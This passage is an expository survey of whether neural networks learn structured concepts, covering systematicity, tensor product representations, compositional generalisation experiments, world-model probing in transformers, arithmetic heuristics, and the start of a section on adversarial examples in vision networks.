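The conclusion leaves one way out. A network could implement a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to this, but in that case the classical system would do the explaining and connectionism would describe only the machinery underneath. As *Connectionism and the language of thought* puts the dilemma, either networks merely associate unstructured representations, which is too little to account for much of thought, or they process structured ones and tell psychologists nothing new. (The article goes on to argue that the whole dilemma rests on a misunderstanding.)

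The claim that classical systems explain systematicity is the weak point. A programmer could write a symbolic grammar in which only Ann ever introduces anyone, which would block I(b, c, a). Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but reply that the restriction takes an extra rule, which would itself need justifying. A classical system is thus systematic by default, but it doesn't have to be. This makes the contrast less sharp than the original argument suggests, because both kinds of system can be systematic or unsystematic, and they differ in which of these takes extra work.

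### Systematic behaviour and its explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas explain why systematic behavior alone would not satisfy them by imagining a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store these as a list and use them all perfectly. A list may be the most efficient method for such a small language.

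But a list could also have contained only aRb, or every sentence except bRa. There are 15 ways to choose at least one sentence out of four, and nothing about lists favours the complete set. If every speaker has all four, the list doesn't explain why. Two names, one relation and a rule that lets either name go on either side do explain it, because together they produce all four sentences and cannot produce only three.

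A high score on a test of new combinations therefore only partly answers the 1988 challenge. A full answer must explain why a mind or network that can represent aRb should also be able to represent bRa.

### Binding words to roles

Smolensky accepted that connectionist networks are not automatically systematic, and proposed a way to build systematicity in. His proposal solves the binding problem, which also affects the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, it contains no information about how those concepts are arranged. Suppose "cats" has the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" has (3, 1). If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both get the vector (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3).

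In a tensor product representation, which Smolensky described in 1990, the roles have vectors too. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The tensor product of a word and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is a matrix that contains every product of a number from the word's vector and a number from the role's vector. The word supplies the rows and the role supplies the columns. The code for a sentence is the sum of the matrices for its word–role pairs:

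```
cats chase dogs  =  cats ⊗ subject  +  dogs ⊗ object

                    ( 1  0 )     ( 0  3 )     ( 1  3 )
                    ( 2  0 )  +  ( 0  1 )  =  ( 2  1 )

dogs chase cats  =  dogs ⊗ subject  +  cats ⊗ object

                    ( 3  0 )     ( 0  1 )     ( 3  1 )
                    ( 1  0 )  +  ( 0  2 )  =  ( 1  2 )
```

The two sentences now have different codes. With these role vectors, anyone can read the subject from the left column and the object from the right one. Other role vectors hide the structure. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the codes are

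```
cats chase dogs  =  ( 4  −2 )        dogs chase cats  =  ( 4   2 )
                    ( 3   1 )                            ( 3  −1 )
```

and no single number stands for a word or a role. Simple arithmetic still recovers the words. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", multiply each row by (1, 1), add up the products and halve the result. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "cats". This procedure, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

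A network could also distinguish the sentences by having one concept for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this unlikely for language models because it would take a huge number of concepts. With 1,000 nouns and two roles, it would require 2,000 vectors, compared with 1,002 for Smolensky's method. It would also leave systematicity unexplained, since a network with a concept for cats as subjects would not automatically have one for cats as objects. In a tensor product representation, any word that has a vector can fill any role that has one.

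Defenders of the classical view were not persuaded. *On being systematically connectionist* mentions several connectionist models offered as answers to the challenge, but reports no known case of a major supporter of the classical view conceding the point in print. One reason for resistance is that Smolensky had put the structure in by hand. Goodale and Mascarenhas still object that networks have become systematic only through strong constraints on their design. In 1990 Smolensky suggested that networks might learn such representations without help, but networks then were too weak to learn a language at all.

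### Practising on invented languages

More recent work has mostly tested behaviour, and networks trained in the usual way do badly. In SCAN, a standard test, a network has to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one version, the verb "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the usual way got 99% of these wrong.

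Lake and Baroni thought that networks might get better at this kind of generalisation by practising it (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their version, meta-learning for compositionality, uses invented languages whose sentences describe rows of coloured circles.

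In one such language, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The word "fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. The word "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. Someone who has learned these rules from examples can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green, red, green, and "kiki" then moves blue to the front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

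Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 such tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. The network received worked examples and a new sentence in one input, and had to produce the circles for that sentence. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and tested it on a new language. It had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input, as a language model does when a prompt contains examples.

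Twenty-five people took the same test, studying 14 examples and then interpreting 10 new sentences. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself. The participants answered exactly right 80.7% of the time, and the network's sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time. On sentences whose answers were longer than any in the examples, the participants were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The best of the trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

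The network matches people closely partly because of how it was trained. Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into the correct answers, in roughly the proportions in which people made them. One common error was to translate every word into a single circle, as if "fep" were a colour. This mistake accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's.

The benchmarks are better evidence that practice helps, because they involved no human errors. The error rate on the "jump" test fell from 99% to 0.22%. On COGS, where the task is to translate English sentences into their logical forms, the error rate for new words and new combinations of words fell from 6.1% to 0.87%. But the network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than any in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni presented their work as a successful answer to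 Fodor and Pylyshyn, but warned that the method does not extend to tasks unlike those used in training.

### Where the practised network breaks down

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that generalised best, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept Lake and Baroni's worked examples and replaced the test sentence with one of 100 randomly generated ones. They tried each sentence with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 sentences, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

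The network sometimes failed on instructions very similar to ones it could interpret. If we translate the three function words as "thrice", "surround" and "after", and blue is the colour whose word appeared only by itself, the network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". It gave the correct answer, three blues followed by red, blue, red, in 46% of cases, or 64% if the worked examples came in shuffled order. A learner that had grasped the rules should do equally well whichever colour's word appeared only by itself, but with the examples in their fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

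The network also failed to learn rules just outside its training range. Every rule it had practised produced between two and eight circles. From examples, it could learn a new rule that repeated a colour any number of times within that range, although less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which means leaving it as it is, so long answers cannot have been the only problem. Outside the range, it failed even when it could have copied the answer from the examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rules that produced four circles. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though their training had included shorter and longer repetitions.

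The failures outside the practised range are consistent with Lake and Baroni's own warning. The 25 sentences the network never got right are more damaging, because they use the same rules and examples as the test it had passed. People got almost a fifth of the original sentences wrong, so a fair comparison would also need human results on the new ones, which nobody has collected. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, which is hard to doubt for a rule such as "repeat once".

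They conclude that current networks without special constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. That goes further than these experiments show, because the evidence comes from networks thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. They do cite GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model dates from 2023. Their other objection, which does not depend on scores, is that Lake and Baroni showed that practice can make a network more systematic but did not explain how the network does it or whether the practice guarantees it.

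### Looking for roles inside a network

An explanation of that kind requires looking at the representations. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks form tensor product representations during training even though nobody has designed them to. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to replace a network's activation vectors with the output of a single equation:

E ≈ W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

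Here E is the network's vector for a list or sentence, f_i is the vector for the i-th word and r_i is the vector for its role. The matrix W and the constant b turn the sum of the tensor products into a vector of the same length as E. The researchers choose the roles in advance, for example "subject" and "object" or "first word" and "second word". They then keep the network fixed and train the word vectors, role vectors, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's vectors.

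To test the equation, the researchers then replace the network's own vector with the equation's and run the rest of the network. If the final answer is still right, the equation has captured the information the network needs.

The method worked well on small networks that reversed lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to adding up their vectors, the replacement worked poorly. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the one with 21 positions, so the success was not simply due to having many numbers to adjust. Simple addition did approximate the vectors fairly well in networks that learned to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original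 order is irrelevant. Like Hinton's family-tree network, these networks gave little weight to information the task did not require.

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20b. A language model has a separate vector for every token, so they used the one at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence can accumulate. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone. The network perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", from both the language model's vector and the equation's. With more complex sentences, the equation worked better when the roles were word positions than when they were grammatical functions. These results show that the full stop's vector contains the words and their arrangement in a form that the equation can reproduce, but not that the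 language models use this information, because a separate network decoded it.

A larger experiment on GPT-OSS closed this gap. The model solved arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and changed English sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for each problem, at every token and in all 25 layers. The replacements worked best when they used roles specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object", and assumed that each token's vector also encodes the tokens before it. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. The tasks were simple enough for a short conventional program to solve, and the researchers had to work out the roles themselves. Ordinary prose, where the relevant roles are much less clear, remains untested.

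### Moving a word into another role

If the representation is a sum of word–role pairs, it should be possible to replace one pair without changing the others. For example, McCoy and colleagues start with the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They subtract the vector that the equation gives for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object. The network then behaves as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

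They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. Some examples are:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Moving a letter from one list to another in Python code | 95.0% |
| Moving an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Moving a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
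| Moving a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Editing the vector at a word was usually enough to replace that word with another. Changing a word's role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors at other tokens. GPT-OSS apparently spreads information about structure across more tokens than it does information about which words are present.

These edits might have changed only a word's position in the sequence, without affecting grammar. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in structure. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" in front of "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place and from the subject's prepositional phrase to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift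 moves it from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence they were made for, but 12 of the 16 mismatched combinations worked at most 7% of the time. The other four, all involving relative clauses, worked between 38% and 61% of the time, so position still has some influence in complicated sentences.

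McCoy and colleagues last tested whether GPT-OSS and the other networks build the code for a word in a role from two parts, one for the word and one for the role, or store each combination separately. They retrained the equation without certain pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject. For those pairs, the equation had to combine what it had learned about scientists in other roles with what it had learned about other subjects. If the network stored every pair separately, that information would not help, and the equation could do no better than assign the leftover words to the empty roles at random. With n unseen pairs, a random assignment is right in 1/n! of cases, which is a half for two pairs and a sixth for three.

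The results were well above this level for nearly all the networks when several pairs were new. The exceptions were a small transformer that rearranged letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic problems. The codes for word–role pairs therefore usually follow a common recipe, as Smolensky had proposed. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the equation. GPT-OSS's training text presumably included many examples of scientists doing things, so this experiment does not show how the model would handle a combination that was new to it.

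### How much of the challenge is left

GPT-OSS, one of the networks that McCoy and colleagues studied, represents sentences and formulas as combinations of parts, and changing one part changes the model's answers in the expected way. The networks in the study therefore do not fit well with Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of connectionist networks as systems whose representations have no internal structure and whose processes cannot respond to such structure. The result also weakens the complaint that a designer always has to build in the structure, because these language models are ordinary transformers trained on text.

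It does not explain why a network that can represent one combination must be able to represent the others. In a 2020 study that McCoy and colleagues discuss, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks on sentences in which a word such as "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject. The networks often made mistakes when the word later appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form structured codes only for the combinations it has met. They compare this to the "king" and "queen" analogy in word2vec, which would fail if the training text had never contained "queen", because training could not have given that word a suitable vector. If they are right, a network with structured representations could still understand "the hedgehog saw Ann" but not "Ann saw the hedgehog", a kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn say no human mind has.

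A defender of the classical view could also claim these findings as support, since a network with roles and fillers looks much like an implementation of a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues reply that the match is only approximate. About one edit in ten failed. When their separate network reconstructed complex sentences from a middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with the tidier vectors from the equation. They favour Smolensky's 1988 view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They don't know whether the deviations are noise or help with the less regular parts of language. But if approximate symbols are what makes GPT-OSS systematic, then symbols belong in the explanation, which is much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

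In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a system solves from how it solves it. Language, logic and computer code are symbolic systems, so symbols are the right terms for describing the problem, but a network trained on them learns to approximate the solution in its own way. They note that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data, and that people are not perfectly systematic either. On this view, the kinds of behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer count as evidence, because networks now show them too.

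This suggests that language models are systematic because people use names freely as subjects and objects, and a model has to do the same to predict their sentences well. This is a less convincing explanation of why people are systematic, since people invented the languages. Griffiths and colleagues note that children also get practice with symbolic systems, especially at school, but that networks trained on roughly as much data as a child receives do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. McCoy and colleagues propose applying DISCOVER to recordings of brain activity, which could show whether people bind words to roles in the same way.

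## Are the learned concepts real or collections of shortcuts?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the concept means. If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a green background is a shortcut for "cow". On the sceptical view, an apparent concept in a language model is often a large collection of shortcuts and narrow rules, each right for a limited range of inputs. If those ranges together cover nearly all the training data, the collection gives the same answers there as the concept would, so researchers cannot tell the two apart using test questions from the same source.

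Inputs that differ from the training data can show whether a network has learned a concept or a collection of shortcuts. A network with the concept uses one mechanism for every case, so what it learns from some cases carries over to the rest. A network that relies on a collection of rules fails when no rule applies or the wrong one does, even in cases that may be easy for a person.

### A solver that fails the easiest puzzle

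The 15 puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides the tiles into order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions produced by a conventional algorithm. Each solution listed the starting board in 16 tokens and then the moves. On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed on two. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model cannot have memorised the boards.

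Yet it failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. Both times it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It had given its first mistake a probability of over 97% in each case. Bhatia explains that only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting boards probably include none.

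But every training solution ends on the solved board, so the model had already seen positions one move from the end a million times, always after a long series of moves. If it had used a single representation of the board that didn't depend on how the position arose, it should have coped with these positions whether or not a long series of moves came first. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it lacked such a representation or had one and failed to use it.

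### Defining a concept and using it

The best-known evidence for the sceptical reading in large language models comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the reason exams work for people. A short exam can test a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the concept. If f(x) records whether a model accepts x as a correct use of the concept, and f* is the right interpretation, then Potemkin understanding means that

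f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f*

The name refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, produce their own and edit given ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. They classified about 28% of examples incorrectly, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

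A second test checked whether each model's answers were consistent. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether its output was an example of that concept. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, meaning its answers conflicted in about a third of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 0.03. Because the scores differ so widely, inconsistency can't be a fixed property of language models.

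One objection is that people also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answered with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not report giving the tasks to a human comparison group. Some of the questions also call for judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. The researchers also tried a stricter test of understanding, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better. But success required ten further correct answers, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row only 35% of the time.

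Newer models still show gaps of this kind, but the size depends heavily on the task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off, scored 0.93 to 0.96 when judging whether items were acceptable. When they had to list the acceptable items, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on code. This is weak evidence that the models lack the concept, since a person who recognises every mammal would also forget a few when listing them.

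Models that correctly infer people's mental states can still fail to apply what they inferred. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time on one benchmark, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. On another benchmark, the gap between the two kinds of task ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points across the models tested. *DialToM* (2026) found a gap between inferring mental states and using them to forecast a conversation in all 14 models it tested. Excluding one older model that did badly at both tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap.

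The opposite pattern also occurs. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether 16 models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, could work out a concept from one example and a few counterexamples. Ten models scored only 0.46 to 0.69 even when the items were described in text, which ruled out misread images as the cause. When the rule was stated, all but the smallest InternVL model scored at least 0.98. These models could apply a definition but had trouble finding one, so a general inability to use definitions cannot explain both sets of results.

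### A street map inside a taxi model

A model's errors are easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what it should have learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their data covered 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route.

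Legal turns are a weak test. In a game where players fill seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, by dropping in one disc at a time, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. They tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. The models did poorly on these tests. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes had streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets, and the models' navigation broke down when the researchers forced detours.

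Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate of these models, which had learned from random routes. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each intersection and used these directions to identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activation vector so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% after similar edits with random intersections.

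So the model had a good map, but it made wrong turns because it sometimes represented its position incorrectly. It stores the intersections in superposition, with thousands of directions packed into a small part of the layer. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. Such situations made up 0.1% of the model's usual inputs but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the distorted map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

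However, the sceptics were largely right about the models trained on shortest routes. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one of these models and 17.1% in another, and both models almost never reached their destination when forced to take detours. The second had the same size and design as the model with the good map, so the difference probably came from the training routes. Predicting random routes depends on knowing the individual streets, but a model trained only on efficient routes can predict them from the general direction of the destination, which both of these models did represent.

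### Gravity or ellipses

A similar test uses planetary motion, with a physical law instead of a map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it further on a few examples from a related task and observed how it generalised. A model's inductive bias, which leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, should reveal what it has already learned.

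The related task was to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems it was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them sensible. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law all five times.

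Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other times. Most of the results were poor, although these models can state Newton's law. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have had the concept of gravity without recognising that it applied.

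The small transformer may have failed because it read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave similar transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (0.9). With two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

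The mathematics suggests why. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that receives only the last two positions lacks just the acceleration, so it has to compute something equivalent to the force. A model with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It also predicts more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

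A network can therefore lack the concept researchers look for and have a different, coherent one. The result doesn't fully vindicate the original model, because Liu and colleagues fixed the mass of the sun, which makes the force depend on position alone. They also tested only whether probes could detect the concept, not whether the network used it.

Vafa and colleagues saw a related pattern when they trained an Othello model further to report the board. It often got the position wrong but the set of legal moves right, as if it had recovered only enough of the board to determine the legal moves. The model may still represent the full board, however. The taxi model also gives intersections with the same legal moves similar representations, but it can still tell them apart. The similarity even protects it from errors, because when it mistakes one intersection for another, a move that is legal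 at the wrong one is usually legal at the right one.

### Arithmetic by many rules

Researchers have directly observed a collection of narrow rules inside models doing arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped in activations from other problems to locate the parts that affected the answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly normal performance. About 91% of these units followed a recognisable rule. For example, one unit was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range.

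A few rules together can give the answer, even though no single rule does. Suppose one group of units favours results from 150 to 179, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. Nikankin and colleagues confirmed that the model relies on such combinations. Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

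They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. But the example also shows how a bag of rules can work as a general method within a limited range. A full set of rules for last digits, remainders after division by 3 and blocks of 30 numbers would give every answer in the range it covers. It would fail for larger numbers, which a person who can add and carry digits could still handle. Adding and carrying digits would have been hard for these models to learn, because they read 226 as a single token, not as separate digits.

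Other researchers describe the same ability as a single algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models, including GPT-J, which was one of the four in the earlier study, represent a number as a point on a helix. The position along the helix gives the number's size, and the angle around it repeats like the hand of a clock. Middle layers combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers extract the answer from it. The two accounts may describe different stages of one computation, since a unit that takes its input from a helix would look like a rule about a range or a remainder. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating features play a part but think the full mechanism contains much more.

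In a simpler case, the evidence for a general rule is clear. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned addition on a clock, where the count starts again after a fixed number. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Training by gradient descent can produce one compact rule, such as adding numbers by adding their angles on a clock, at least when the task is narrow and the rule is short. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

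### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training tends to split one idea into several disconnected copies (fracture) and to let ideas that should be separate affect each other (entanglement). A model with these flaws could perform well on everything in its training data but struggle to extend its ideas to areas with few examples.

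Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its coordinates, so one picture shows the network's entire output, and each hidden unit's activations can be drawn as a picture too. The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where users chose the images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from them. The second has the same architecture, but the researchers trained it by gradient descent to copy the first one's skull.

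The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but in the first, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. Changing one of its weights can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The second network has learned the two halves of the face separately. Its layers show no symmetry until the final one, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

This result shows that a network can behave perfectly without an orderly representation, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. Representing symmetry does little to help a network reproduce a single picture, since it never has to produce a second face. By contrast, Hinton's family-tree network formed shared features because each one helped with many facts. The evolved network also had an unusual history. People had selected its ancestors for their interesting shapes, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did.

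For language models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly odd failures. GPT-3 could correctly add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three attempts it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training data may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but then no improvement in behaviour could count against their hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the model's internal representations.

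The internal evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features for smallness between languages, which is the opposite of fracturing a concept into separate copies. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found behavioural evidence that some open-weight models mix up moral value with grammatical correctness or economic value when they rate things. When the models reasoned step by step first, the correlation with grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 affected models, and the correlation with economic value remained significant in 4 of 19. Most of them could therefore keep the concepts apart, but did not by default.

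### Solving open mathematical problems

The best evidence against narrow recall comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) opens by describing how quickly the evidence changed. Researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Such models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. AI systems have since settled many other long-standing problems.

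A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. It could still combine familiar techniques, as human mathematicians do, but every step has to be correct. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 13% of its attempts will be free of errors. Rules that reliably produce long new proofs must therefore agree with the mathematical concepts almost everywhere, including in combinations that never appeared in the training text, which makes it hard to justify calling them mere shortcuts.

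Search can make up for some unreliability. A system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps only those that pass a proof checker can succeed even if most of its steps are poor. Search is less likely to explain a solution found in one attempt, although the model may have tried and dropped many ideas in its written reasoning.

Even a flawless proof is little evidence of how the model represents its concepts. The model might have one representation of a prime number or a dozen overlapping ones, just as the two networks drew the same skull in different ways. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the representations during a proof, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model's map.

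Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Bhatia's model solved hard puzzles but failed on the easiest one, because a puzzle that is easy for a person can still be far from the training data. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to learning. A definition settles every case and a checker can find every mistake, so training can keep correcting a model's rules until they match the concept. No comparable definition or checker exists for deciding whether a Reddit message shows the sunk cost fallacy, and a model that can prove new theorems may still get that wrong.

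## Why do small changes to an image fool vision networks?

Vision networks also learn concepts such as "dog" without a definition or a checker, from labelled photographs. They can be very accurate on new photographs from the same source, but in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that this accuracy is a poor guide to how they classify slightly altered versions of those photographs. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different answer. The changes were invisible to the eye, but the network labelled an altered image of a school bus "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs or other training photographs, so the weakness was not specific to one trained network.

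### The worst change of a given size

Most later work fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harmful one. Let x be the image as a list of pixel values, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error. An adversarial perturbation of size ε is then

η* = argmax J(θ, x + η, y), subject to |η_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker may alter all of them at once. Digital photographs usually store brightness in 256 steps, so a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to eight steps. The definition assumes that a change within the limit ε cannot turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else, which is a safe assumption when ε is small but false when it is large.

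Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, but backpropagation gives a cheap approximation. The method that computes how the error depends on each weight can also compute how it depends on each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this for the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

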